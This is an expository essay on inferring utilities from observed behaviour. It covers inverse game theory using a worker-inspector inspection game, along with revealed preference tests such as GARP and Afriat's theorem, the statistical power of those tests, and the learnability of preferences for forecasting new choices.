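# Inferring utilities from observed behaviour: revealed preference, inverse game theory and the limits of fixed data

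## Games, utilities and the question of working backwards from behaviour

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people or organisations make choices and each one's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists usually start from what the players want, written as numbers called utilities (higher is better), and work out how they will act. In inverse game theory, an observer starts from how the players act and tries to work out their utilities. Economists have studied a one-person version, called revealed preference, since Paul Samuelson's work in the first half of the twentieth century. They ask what a shopper's purchases at various prices imply about the shopper's tastes. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) remarked in *Inverse Game Theory* that the version with several players had received much less attention, although it "arises just as naturally" as the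 forward question.

### A worker and an inspector

A small inspection game is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Such games grew out of the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace their later use in auditing and environmental surveillance. This section uses the workplace version that Merlone, Orlando and Dal Forno (2024), in *Dynamical inspection game with continuous strategies*, take from the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. A worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer, the inspector, simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. Working costs the worker an effort *g* and produces output worth *v* to the inspector. Inspecting costs the inspector *h*. The inspector pays a wage *w* unless an inspection catches the worker shirking, and both *g* and *h* are smaller than *w*.

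With *w* = 10, *g* = 4, *h* = 2 and *v* = 15, the utilities are as follows, with the worker's listed first in each cell.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 6, 3 | 6, 5 |
| Shirk | 0, −2 | 10, −10 |

A table like this describes a normal-form game, which consists of the players, the actions open to each, and each player's utility for every combination of actions.

No cell of the table is stable. If the inspector is sure to inspect, the worker works. But then inspecting is a waste of 2, so the inspector stops, so the worker shirks, so the inspector starts again. Each player has to be somewhat unpredictable, which in the theory means playing a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over one's own actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Write *x* for a player's own strategy, *y* for the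 strategies of everyone else and *u* for the player's expected utility. The condition is

*u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *y*) for every action *a* open to the player,

and it has to hold for every player at once.

A player who mixes between two actions must therefore expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise the player would do better to drop the worse one. This condition is enough to solve the game. If the inspector inspects with probability *q*, working always earns the worker 6 and shirking earns 10(1 − *q*), and these are equal at *q* = 0.4. If the worker works with probability *p*, inspecting earns the inspector 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and not inspecting earns 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), and these are equal at *p* = 0.8. In symbols, the inspector inspects with probability *g*/*w* and the worker works with probability 1 − *h*/*w*. Merlone and colleagues note that the game has no other equilibrium.

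Oddly, in equilibrium the worker's cost of effort determines how often the inspector inspects, and the cost of inspection determines how often the worker shirks. An observer who wants to infer how much the worker dislikes working should therefore look at how often the inspector inspects.

Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently. Correlated equilibrium drops that requirement. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from some joint distribution *P* and privately tells each player their own part, rather as a traffic light tells each driver at a junction whether to go. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is always at least as good as disobeying:

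Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything *b* that the others might do, and the inequality holds for each player, each recommended action *a* and each alternative *a*′. Every Nash equilibrium passes this test, and in many games a great deal else does too.

In the worker and inspector game nothing else does. Write WI for the probability of work with inspection, SN for shirking without it, and so on. A worker whom the mediator tells to work will obey only if 6·WI ≥ 4·WN, and one told to shirk only if 4·SN ≥ 6·SI. For the inspector the conditions are 8·SI ≥ 2·WI and 2·WN ≥ 8·SN. Strung together they give

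WI ≤ 4·SI ≤ (8/3)·SN ≤ (2/3)·WN ≤ WI,

a chain that ends where it began, so every step must be an equality. That leaves one distribution, with WI = 0.32, WN = 0.48, SI = 0.08 and SN = 0.12, and it is the Nash equilibrium already found. Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, shows that all "competitive" two-by-two games behave like this, whereas games of coordination, such as two drivers settling who goes first, have a whole polytope of correlated equilibria with five corners.

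Regret is a different kind of notion, because it applies to a history of play and presupposes no equilibrium. A player's regret after *T* rounds is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned, given what the others actually did:

*R*(*T*) = max over *a* of Σ [*u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)], summed over rounds *t* = 1, …, *T*.

If the inspector inspects on three days out of ten and the worker works on all ten, the worker earns 60. Shirking every day would have earned 70, so regret is 10, or 1 a day. Regret can also be negative. For example, a worker who happened to shirk on exactly the seven days without an inspection would have earned 88, more than either fixed action. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls a learning procedure no-regret if average regret, *R*(*T*)/*T*, tends to zero whatever the rest of the world does. A player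 using such a procedure need not know the other players' utilities, or even, at the start, its own.

### Four things one might want from the record

Suppose an observer cannot see the table but has watched this pair long enough to be certain that inspections happen on 40% of days and work on 80%. The observer knows how the wage scheme operates but not the four numbers behind it, and assumes that the two play a Nash equilibrium. What the observer can conclude depends on which of four aims the observer has, and discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them.

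The most modest aim is to rationalise the behaviour, which means finding some utilities under which the assumed theory of play allows it. The true values do this, but so do *w* = 100, *g* = 40 and *h* = 20. A table of zeros also works, because players who are indifferent between all outcomes have no reason to deviate. Kuleshov and Schrijvers rule that case out by normalising each player's utility parameters to sum to one. Rationalising the behaviour therefore shows only that the record does not contradict the theory.

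To identify the utilities is to determine them uniquely, up to some stated equivalence, from perfectly known behaviour. Here the observer can do so only partly. The behaviour gives the ratios *g*/*w* = 0.4 and *h*/*w* = 0.2, and therefore both costs if the wage is a known sum of money. It does not give the value of output, *v*, because the inspector receives *v* whenever the worker works, whether or not there is an inspection, so *v* does not affect the inspector's choice between inspecting and not inspecting. Two games are strategically equivalent when each player's utility differences between their own actions are the same in both. Changing *v* produces a strategically equivalent game, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an observer cannot distinguish such games by behaviour alone.

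Prediction in a new situation may need less than this. If the wage doubles and the two costs stay the same, the equilibrium formulas predict inspections on 20% of days and work on 90%, whatever the value of *v*. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives up exact identification and looks for a reward function (machine learning's usual term for a utility function) that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour. But other predictions depend on *v*. Suppose the inspector gains the option of closing the business for a utility of zero. The old record would be the same at *v* = 15 and *v* = 12, but at 15 the inspector's equilibrium payoff is 2 and the business stays open, while at 12 it is −0.4 and the business closes.

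Judging welfare is harder still. Merlone and colleagues observe that the combined payoff is greatest when the worker works and the inspector does not inspect. In the table that outcome is worth 11, against an average of 8 in equilibrium. The loss is *v* × *h*/*w*, so its size depends on the one number that the record does not determine. Adding the two players' utilities also requires a common scale, which their choices do not provide. Some economists prefer to judge welfare without utilities. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, count one option as better than another, roughly, if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, such a criterion is attractive because it respects choice directly and needs no possibly unverifiable assumptions about what people really want. So one can explain behaviour without judging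 welfare, and perhaps judge welfare without explaining behaviour.

### Who asks

People who ask the inverse question differ in which of these four aims they have. An economist or experimenter testing a theory may need only rationalisation. Kuleshov and Schrijvers, for example, suggest that experimenters check whether a model admits any utilities that fit their data. Auction analysts want more, because a seller choosing a reserve price would like to know what bidders think the item is worth, and the bids analysts see need not equal that value. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), which deals with games where one side commits first and the other responds, gives the similar example of an online shopping platform that sees what shoppers buy at each sale price but knows little about their utilities.

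Market designers need to know how people would act under rules that do not exist yet. Kuleshov and Schrijvers imagine mechanisms that adjust their own rules after learning users' utilities, for instance to raise profits. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) still list mechanism design among the main reasons for wanting to know hidden utilities, along with prediction and counterfactual analysis. In a less obvious application, Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022) apply their method to the historical advertising budgets of Coca-Cola and Pepsi in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*.

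### From an assumption about play to a set of utilities

Whatever the aim, the inference follows the same steps. The observer makes an assumption about how people play and combines it with data to derive constraints on the utilities, usually linear equations or inequalities. The observer then keeps the utilities that satisfy all the constraints.

The worker's side of the example shows how little may come out at the far end. Forget the wage scheme and let the worker's four utilities be anything. The worker mixes, so working and shirking must be equally good when the inspector inspects 40% of the time:

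0.4 [*u*(work, inspect) − *u*(shirk, inspect)] + 0.6 [*u*(work, no inspection) − *u*(shirk, no inspection)] = 0.

This is one equation in four unknowns. The true bracketed differences, 6 and −4, satisfy it, but so do 3 and −2, and so do −6 and 4. The last pair describes a worker who prefers to shirk when inspected and to work when not. We can rule out that worker by common sense, but doing so adds an assumption that is not in the data.

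Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, call all the payoffs consistent with the observed behaviour the feasible payoff set (econometricians say "identified set"). They argue for estimating the whole set and leaving any choice of a single member until later. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, instead search for one choice of payoff-function parameters that makes the observed behaviour an equilibrium. A single answer is convenient for simulation, but on its own it does not show that the peculiar worker fitted just as well.

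The choice of assumption about players' behaviour can determine whether the inferred utilities include the true ones. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026), which infers drivers' utilities from simulated traffic, describes this choice as a central challenge of the field. In the earlier example, the worker worked on all ten days and inspections took place on three. Suppose that the true cost of effort, *g*, is 4, and that an observer who knows the wage is 10 wants to infer *g*. If the observer assumes that constant work is a best reply to inspections on 30% of days, they infer that 10 − *g* ≥ 7, so they wrongly conclude that *g* is at most 3. If they assume only that the worker's average regret is at most 1, they infer that 10 − *g* ≥ 7 − 1, which gives the looser but correct bound that *g* is at most 4.

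The type of data also varies. Maddux and colleagues treat snapshots as approximate equilibria. For trajectories, such as firms changing their prices in response to one another, they assume only that each move roughly improves on the player's previous action. If no parameters fit perfectly, they keep the ones that violate the assumption least.

### Two complaints

Zhang and colleagues have two objections to most of this work. The first is that researchers often assume the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, an assumption they call "arguably unrealistic, especially because Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute". PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but most computer scientists believe there is no fast general method for finding one. The implied argument is that players can hardly be relied on to find an equilibrium if no efficient algorithm can. Aguirre Salazar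 and colleagues raise the same objection and add that Nash equilibrium often doesn't match empirical data, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

It is unclear how widely the argument from hardness applies. Finding an equilibrium is hard in general, but the worker and inspector game took only a few lines of algebra. The difficulty also affects the players rather than the observer. Kuleshov and Schrijvers grant that Nash equilibrium may describe human behaviour badly because equilibria are hard to find, but they show that finding utilities to fit a given equilibrium is easy.

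The other complaint concerns static data, meaning a fixed record that the observer had no part in producing. Zhang and colleagues write that such data often lead to "trivial impossibility results", because the record doesn't contain enough information to determine what the players want. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* gives a precise version of this problem, in which the rewards cannot be recovered exactly from one fixed pair of strategies whenever the linear system that links behaviour to rewards has no inverse. The peculiar worker above is a small example of the same problem.

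How much it matters that the observer doesn't know *v* depends on the observer's aim and on what could remedy the problem. The observer could predict the effect of a higher wage without knowing *v*. Zhang and colleagues propose that an outside party pay the players and watch how they respond. This would soon expose a worker who enjoys being caught, but it would not reveal *v*, because their method also recovers utilities only up to strategic equivalence.

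## Testing whether one person's choices fit any utility function

The inverse question was first studied for a single chooser, which is still the easiest case because the observer needs no theory of how players respond to one another. In 1938 Samuelson proposed that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. According to lecture notes by Alan G. Isaac, Samuelson hoped to free the theory of the consumer from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" by stating its axioms in terms of purchases. But utility returned to the theory, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat published the field's central theorem, which identifies exactly which lists of purchases a sensible utility function can explain.

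### A ban on cycles

Suppose the observer has a list of purchases. On occasion *t* the prices are *p*ₜ and the shopper buys the bundle *x*ₜ. Write *p*ₜ·*x* for the cost of any bundle *x* at those prices. The bundle *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ, a bundle bought on some other occasion, if

*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ,

and strictly revealed preferred if *x*ₛ was strictly cheaper. In the strict case the shopper could have had *x*ₛ with money left over for a little more of everything. For anyone who always wants more, *x*ₜ must then be better than *x*ₛ and cannot merely equal it.

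The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which Hal Varian formulated in 1982, forbids cycles. If each purchase in a chain *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ is revealed preferred to the next, then *x*ₖ must not be strictly revealed preferred to *x*₁. A utility maximiser obeys GARP because a cycle would require *u*(*x*₁) ≥ *u*(*x*₂) ≥ … ≥ *u*(*x*ₖ) > *u*(*x*₁), which is impossible.

Comparing purchases in pairs is enough with two goods, but not with three or more. Suppose a shopper buys a kilo of fruit a day. On Monday the shopper buys apples, when apples cost 2, pears 1 and plums 3. On Tuesday the shopper buys pears, when pears cost 2, plums 1 and apples 3. On Wednesday the shopper buys plums, when plums cost 2, apples 1 and pears 3. No two days conflict, because in each pair the fruit bought on one day was too expensive on the other. But together the three choices rank apples above pears, pears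 above plums and plums above apples.

The test needs the assumption that the shopper wants more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function rationalises every possible list of purchases. The table of zeros likewise fitted anything the worker and the inspector did.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious: any finite list that passes GARP has a utility function behind it, and a well-behaved one. More exactly, the list passes if and only if there are numbers *u*ₜ and strictly positive numbers *λ*ₜ, one of each per purchase, such that

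*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*.

These are the Afriat inequalities. One can read *u*ₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion *t*, and *λ*ₜ as the utility of an extra unit of money on that occasion. If each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, a bundle that would have cost 3 more than the one bought can be better by at most 3*λ*ₜ, and one that would have cost 3 less must be worse by at least 3*λ*ₜ. Once the purchases are known, the inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution.

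A solution also gives the utility function directly. Define

*U*(*x*) = the smallest, over all occasions *t*, of *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ).

Each term is a straight-line function of the quantities, and it rises with every good because prices and the *λ*ₜ are positive. The minimum of these terms, *U*, is therefore piecewise linear, concave and strictly increasing. At *x*ₜ, the term for occasion *t* equals *u*ₜ and no other term is smaller, by the Afriat inequalities, so *U*(*x*ₜ) = *u*ₜ. Any bundle *y* that the shopper could have afforded instead has *p*ₜ·(*y* − *x*ₜ) ≤ 0, so the term for *t*, and therefore *U*(*y*), is at most *u*ₜ. No affordable bundle has higher utility than *x*ₜ, so *U* explains the purchase.

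Purchases of this kind can therefore never test whether utility is concave, because if any utility function in which more is always better fits the list, a concave one fits it too. The theorem depends on goods being divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a utility maximiser may violate GARP when every good comes in whole units, but that a single divisible good removes the problem, even if the observer doesn't see it. Their survey also covers many related theorems, and mentions some for households and competing firms, where several people's choices have to fit together.

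### Three pairs of purchases

Two goods and two shopping trips are enough to show what the test can and cannot do.

Suppose the shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second at prices (1, 2), and two of the first and one of the second at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 5, but the other bundle would have cost only 4 at the same prices. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The Afriat inequalities also have no solution. They require *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − *λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − *λ*₂, and adding these gives *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ must be positive.

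Now keep the prices and change the purchases to (4, 1) on the first trip and (1, 4) on the second. Each costs 6, and on each trip the other bundle would have cost 9. Neither was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so there is no cycle and the data pass. With *λ*₁ = *λ*₂ = 1 the Afriat inequalities require only that *u*₁ and *u*₂ differ by no more than 3. Setting both to 6 gives

*U*(*x*) = min(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂),

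where *x*₁ and *x*₂ now stand for the quantities of the two goods. A shopper with this utility is indifferent between the two bundles. But *u*₁ = 8 and *u*₂ = 6 satisfy the inequalities just as well, and so do 6 and 8, and the resulting functions rank the bundles in opposite orders. The purchases rationalise perfectly and leave open which bundle the shopper would take if offered a straight choice. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, accordingly treat predicting new purchases as a harder problem than explaining old ones.

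In the third case prices stay at (1, 2) and only income changes, say from 5 to 10. The smaller budget lies inside the larger one. Whatever the shopper buys with 10 was out of reach with 5, so the cheaper bundle can never be revealed preferred to the more expensive one. Every shopper who spends the whole budget therefore passes the test, even one who buys only the first good when poor and only the second when rich. More trips at the same prices would not change this. This is also a practical concern. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) cites earlier work which found that tests on annual data may be weak because incomes grow while relative prices hardly move.

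### How much a pass is worth

Passing the test is evidence of utility maximisation only if someone who was not maximising would probably have failed. Statisticians call the probability that such a person fails the power of the test, and the nested budgets are an extreme case of low power.

Suppose a shopper picks a point at random on each of the two budget lines in the first example. The shopper fails the test only if each point falls on the third of its line that lies inside the other budget. The probability of this is 1/9, so the random shopper passes eight times out of nine. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, made this random shopper the standard benchmark, which involves simulating many such shoppers on the budgets in question and counting how many violate GARP.

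Some tests are very good when judged by the share of random choosers who would fail them. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which compares a language model's budget choices with people's, puts that share at 99.9% for 25 randomly generated budgets. Andreoni and colleagues compute it for two laboratory experiments in which the subjects were clearly not choosing at random. When subjects divided money between themselves and somebody else, 75% of random choosers would fail, but only 9% of the real subjects did. When subjects traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, 91% of random choosers would fail and 44% of the real subjects did.

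Random choice is a crude alternative because real people's choices cluster in certain parts of the budget line. If the budgets cross somewhere else, the test will miss inconsistencies that the simulation suggests it would catch. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build synthetic subjects by drawing a choice for each budget from the choices real subjects made on it. In their two-budget example, about 12% of random choosers fail the test, compared with either 25% or none of the synthetic subjects, depending on where the real choices lay.

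The test can also become easier to pass as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible behaviour that passes GARP tends to one exponentially fast as goods are added. The result assumes that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. Every cycle that violates GARP contains at least one link where prices, averaged equally over the goods, were higher on the first of the two occasions. The second bundle could have been affordable on that occasion only if it was weighted heavily towards the few goods that were relatively cheap then. Bundles are almost never weighted this way when someone spreads spending at random over many goods.

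Crawford and Tian simulated random purchases using price variation matched to grocery records from 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, over 90% of random behaviour passes GARP once there are nine goods. With fifty purchases, the share reaches 95% by twenty goods. So passing GARP may be very weak evidence that a household's grocery choices maximise a utility function.

None of this shows how well the test detects small departures from rationality. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a consumer with ten consistent grocery trips to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They therefore ask how many purchases are needed to detect a departure of a given size. They assume that demand changes smoothly with prices and income, and no faster than a known rate. Given enough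 randomly drawn budgets, any demand function that fits the purchases must then be close to the shopper's true one. If the true one is far from that of any utility maximiser, no utility function can fit the purchases, and the test will probably detect the departure.

Gauthier and colleagues simulated shoppers to estimate how many purchases the GARP test needs to reject at least 90% of those whose demand doesn't come from a utility function. Each shopper buys four goods, and the simulation creates their demand by distorting one that does come from a utility function. For a utility maximiser, after compensation for lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of tea affects coffee purchases exactly as much as the same rise in the price of coffee affects tea purchases. The distortion breaks this symmetry by between 0.02 and 0.25. Two curves they fitted to the results imply that the test needs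 roughly 60 or 110 purchases for the smallest distortion, depending on the curve, and roughly 25 or 30 for the largest. Real tests would probably need more, because prices varied more in the simulation than they usually do in real data.

The same curves imply that a test of expected utility, a stricter theory of choice under risk, needs only about 13 to 29 purchases to detect the smallest distortion. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that GARP's good record and expected utility's bad one may partly reflect the lower sensitivity of the GARP test.

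Economists disagree about how much the test can gain from better methods. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, argued that a powerful test was already available. Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford developed one design that sets each new budget so that the previous bundle is exactly affordable. But when Crawford and Tian simulated that design with ten goods, 97% of random behaviour passed, compared with 77% when budgets were drawn independently. They think the design suits settings where prices vary little. Stronger assumptions make the test harder to pass. With 24 goods and ten purchases, practically all random behaviour passes GARP, but at most 7% passes if the test also assumes that the goods fall into six groups of four and that tastes within each group do not depend on what the shopper buys outside it. A failure might then mean only that the assumed grouping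 is wrong.

In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) instead start from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly, and accept approximate utility maximisation only when the data count against that hypothesis. This seems to me the more honest default when the test has low power.

A failure also needs interpreting, because one small slip is enough to fail GARP. Afriat's efficiency index, a common measure of severity, is roughly the share of the budget that the shopper used consistently. The shopper in the first example scores 0.8, since the bundle passed over would have cost 4 out of the 5 spent. In the experiment with prizes, the failure rate was 44%, but the violations were small on average, with subjects averaging 0.98 against 0.82 for random choosers. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, also measured severity for 38 consumers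 and found their choices very close to optimising.

### Beliefs and attention

Even a powerful test leaves a more philosophical objection standing, which is that a choice reveals a preference only in combination with what the chooser believed and noticed. Someone who leaves home with an umbrella may hate getting wet, or may mind it only a little and be almost sure of rain. Let *G* be the benefit of having the umbrella if it rains, *C* the nuisance of carrying it if it stays dry, and *r* the probability of rain in the owner's mind. Taking the umbrella shows only that

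*r* *G* ≥ (1 − *r*) *C*.

*G* is at least four times *C* if *r* is 0.2, but may be as little as a quarter of *C* if *r* is 0.8. Attention causes a similar problem. A shopper who never looked at the bottom shelf has not rejected the products on it, but an observer working from a price list will conclude that they have.

The same problem arose, less visibly, with the worker in the inspection game. The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in the equation for the worker's utilities were the worker's beliefs about whether an inspection would happen. The observer could fill them in only because Nash equilibrium assumes that players' beliefs about each other are correct.

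A revealed-preference theorist can reply that a utility function is a compact summary of a person's behaviour, which incorporates their stable beliefs, and was never meant to describe their mind. In a lecture reproduced on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, Samuelson compares maximisation in economics to the use of maximum and minimum principles in physics. A physicist can describe a falling apple by its constant acceleration, or as following the path that minimises a certain integral, without supposing that the apple is trying to minimise anything.

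I think this reply works for rationalisation, and for prediction as long as beliefs don't change. It is much weaker for the other aims. Suppose a shopper buys expensive eggs because she mistakenly believes the cheap ones are stale. A utility function that favours expensive eggs fits her choices, but it will mispredict what she buys after the shop puts up a notice that the cheap eggs are fresh, and it would be odd to call the extra expense good for her.

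The theorist's other reply is to add beliefs and attention to the model and test all the assumptions together. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015) for people who maximise expected utility with probabilities that the observer does not know. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean (2015) devised one for people who ration their attention sensibly because it takes effort, and *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) relates it to the classical test. Caplin and Dean's approach needs more detailed data, because the observer has to know the true state of affairs each time the person chose. When a record fails one of these tests, the failure alone does not show whether the mistaken assumption was about tastes, beliefs or attention.

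## Predicting new choices from a fixed record of old ones

Many different utility functions can fit a record that passes GARP, and they can predict different next purchases. The consistent shopper of the last section bought (4, 1) and then (1, 4). Those bundles could have utilities 8 and 6, or 6 and 8. Suppose both goods now cost 1 and the shopper has 5 to spend. On that budget, the utility function built from 8 and 6 is highest at (3.5, 1.5), and the one built from 6 and 8 is highest at (1.5, 3.5). The record gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

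Recording more purchases does not automatically make predictions more reliable. The utility function from Afriat's theorem has one linear piece for every purchase, so it becomes more complex as the record grows. Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that such functions tend to overfit, meaning they follow the observed purchases so closely that they are unreliable for any others.

### Success on fresh budgets

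In *Learning from Revealed Preference* (2006), Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra defined the prediction problem precisely, using a standard from machine learning. Each day a budget (a set of prices and an income) is drawn from a fixed probability distribution that the forecaster does not know, and the shopper buys the best bundle they can afford. After *n* days the forecaster commits to a rule that assigns a predicted bundle to every possible budget. The rule is then judged by how well it predicts the shopper's choices on new budgets from the same distribution.

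The forecaster chooses two tolerances, *ε* for the error on fresh budgets and *δ* for the chance that the *n* days were unrepresentative. A class of utility functions is learnable if there is a number of days *n*(*ε*, *δ*) after which some rule has error at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The same number must work for every utility function in the class and every distribution of budgets. Computer scientists call such a forecast probably approximately correct, or PAC. Gauthier and colleagues measure error as the average distance between the forecast bundle and the real one, while Zadimoghaddam and Roth measure it as the share of budgets on which the forecast bundle is worse for the shopper than the real one.

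This standard is weaker than identifying the utilities, because a forecaster can meet it without knowing what the shopper would do at prices that rarely occur. It still can't be met if nothing is known about the shopper's tastes.

### A class that can do anything

Beigman and Vohra measured the richness of a class by its fat-shattering dimension. Each budget in a list is given a threshold quantity of some good and labelled "high" or "low". The class shatters the list with margin *γ* if thresholds can be chosen so that, for every possible labelling, it contains a shopper who buys at least *γ* more than the threshold on all the high budgets and at least *γ* less on all the low ones. The fat-shattering dimension at margin *γ* is the length of the longest list the class can shatter. If it is ten, every labelling is possible at that margin for some list of ten budgets, but for any list of eleven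 at least one is impossible, which gives the forecaster some basis for prediction.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth recount the result that the dimension is infinite for the class of all monotone utility functions (those in which more is never worse). Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, state that the negative result also holds for utilities that are both monotone and concave, as one would expect from Afriat's theorem.

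The nested budgets of the last section show why. Let both goods cost 1, and let income take 1,000 different values between 5 and 10. At each income the shopper spends everything on the first good or everything on the second. Nested budgets cannot produce a revealed-preference cycle, so each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns fits some well-behaved utility function. With a threshold of 2.5 units of the first good and a margin of 2.5, the class shatters all 1,000 budgets, and the same would hold for a million incomes.

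Suppose all 1,000 incomes are equally likely and the forecaster has watched for 100 days. At least 900 incomes are still unseen. If a coin toss decided the shopper's choice at each income, any forecasting rule would on average be wrong at half of the unseen incomes, and so on at least 45% of new budgets. Since this is an average over all possible patterns of choices, at least one pattern, and therefore at least one utility function, makes the rule do that badly. If the forecaster watches for longer, the same argument works with a longer list of incomes, so no number of days can guarantee accurate forecasts for every shopper and every distribution.

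This result concerns the worst case. The record alone cannot rule out a shopper who switches from all tea to all coffee and back with every extra penny of income, so the forecaster has to assume that shoppers don't behave this way, however implausible such behaviour is.

Beigman and Vohra's repair does this. Zadimoghaddam and Roth describe it as a "bounded-jump condition", and Gauthier and colleagues as the smoothness (Lipschitz) condition that their own test assumes, in which some constant *L* limits how fast demand can change. If *L* is 10, shattering with a margin of 2.5 needs incomes at least half a unit apart, because the shopper's demand must be able to change by 5 units between any two of them. At most eleven such incomes fit between 5 and 10, so the dimension along this line of budgets is finite. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) instead describes the learnable class as Lipschitz-continuous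 valuation functions. For predicting purchases, however, the limit has to apply to demand, because dividing a utility function by a million makes it a million times flatter without changing any purchase.

The guarantee that smoothness provides can require a very large number of observations. In Gauthier and colleagues' version, the number that suffices grows roughly as (1/*ε*)^(*ℓ*+3), where *ℓ* is the number of goods. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by about 128 with four goods and by about 8,000 with ten. Fewer observations may be enough in practice, since the proof counts all smooth functions, including many that no utility maximiser could have. Gauthier and colleagues also concede that the constant *L*, which the forecaster is supposed to know, may be hard to determine.

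### Narrowing a ratio of values

Zadimoghaddam and Roth restrict the form of the utility function instead. In their simplest case utility is linear, so a bundle is worth *v*₁*x*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*x*ₙ, and at most one unit of each good is available. These shoppers violate the smoothness condition, since a tiny price change can switch their spending from one good to another. They are still learnable because their utilities differ only in the *n* values *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ.

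A linear shopper ranks the goods by value per unit of money, *v*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, and buys them in that order until the money runs out. So if the shopper bought more of good *i* than of good *j*, then *v*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ ≥ *v*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ, which is the same as

*v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ ≥ *p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ.

Each purchase thus compares an unknown ratio of values with a known ratio of prices. The algorithm does little more than keep track of these comparisons:

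1. For each pair of goods, start with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of infinity on *v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ.
2. After each purchase, go through the pairs that the shopper bought in unequal amounts. If there was more of *i*, raise the lower bound to *p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ, unless it is already higher. If there was more of *j*, bring the upper bound down to *p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ, unless it is already lower.
3. To forecast a purchase at new prices, take any set of values whose ratios respect all the bounds, rank the goods by value per unit of money, and spend the budget in that order.

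With two goods, the forecaster has only one ratio to learn, the value of the first good relative to the second. Suppose this ratio is 1.5 for the shopper, the second good always costs 1, and the shopper has 1 to spend. When the first good costs 1.2, it is the better buy, so the shopper spends everything on it, and the forecaster learns that the ratio is at least 1.2. When the first good costs 2, the shopper buys the second, and the forecaster learns that the ratio is at most 2. After these two purchases, the interval for the ratio is [1.2, 2].

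A thousand more purchases at the same two prices would leave the range of possible ratios at [1.2, 2]. A better algorithm could not narrow it either, because a shopper with a ratio of 1.3 or 1.9 would have made exactly the same purchases. The forecaster still predicts fresh draws perfectly as long as the price ratio keeps taking these two values, since any ratio strictly inside the interval gives the right forecast at both. Not knowing the exact ratio matters only when the prices change. If the first good costs 1.7, a forecaster who has settled on a ratio of 1.8 will predict that the shopper buys it, but the shopper will buy the other one.

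Varying the prices would have helped far more than recording extra purchases at the same prices. If the price ratio were drawn uniformly at random between 1 and 2, the interval after a hundred purchases would typically be about 0.02 wide. A forecaster who could set the prices would need fewer purchases to reach that width. Zhang and Conitzer use a form of binary search for this case in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*.

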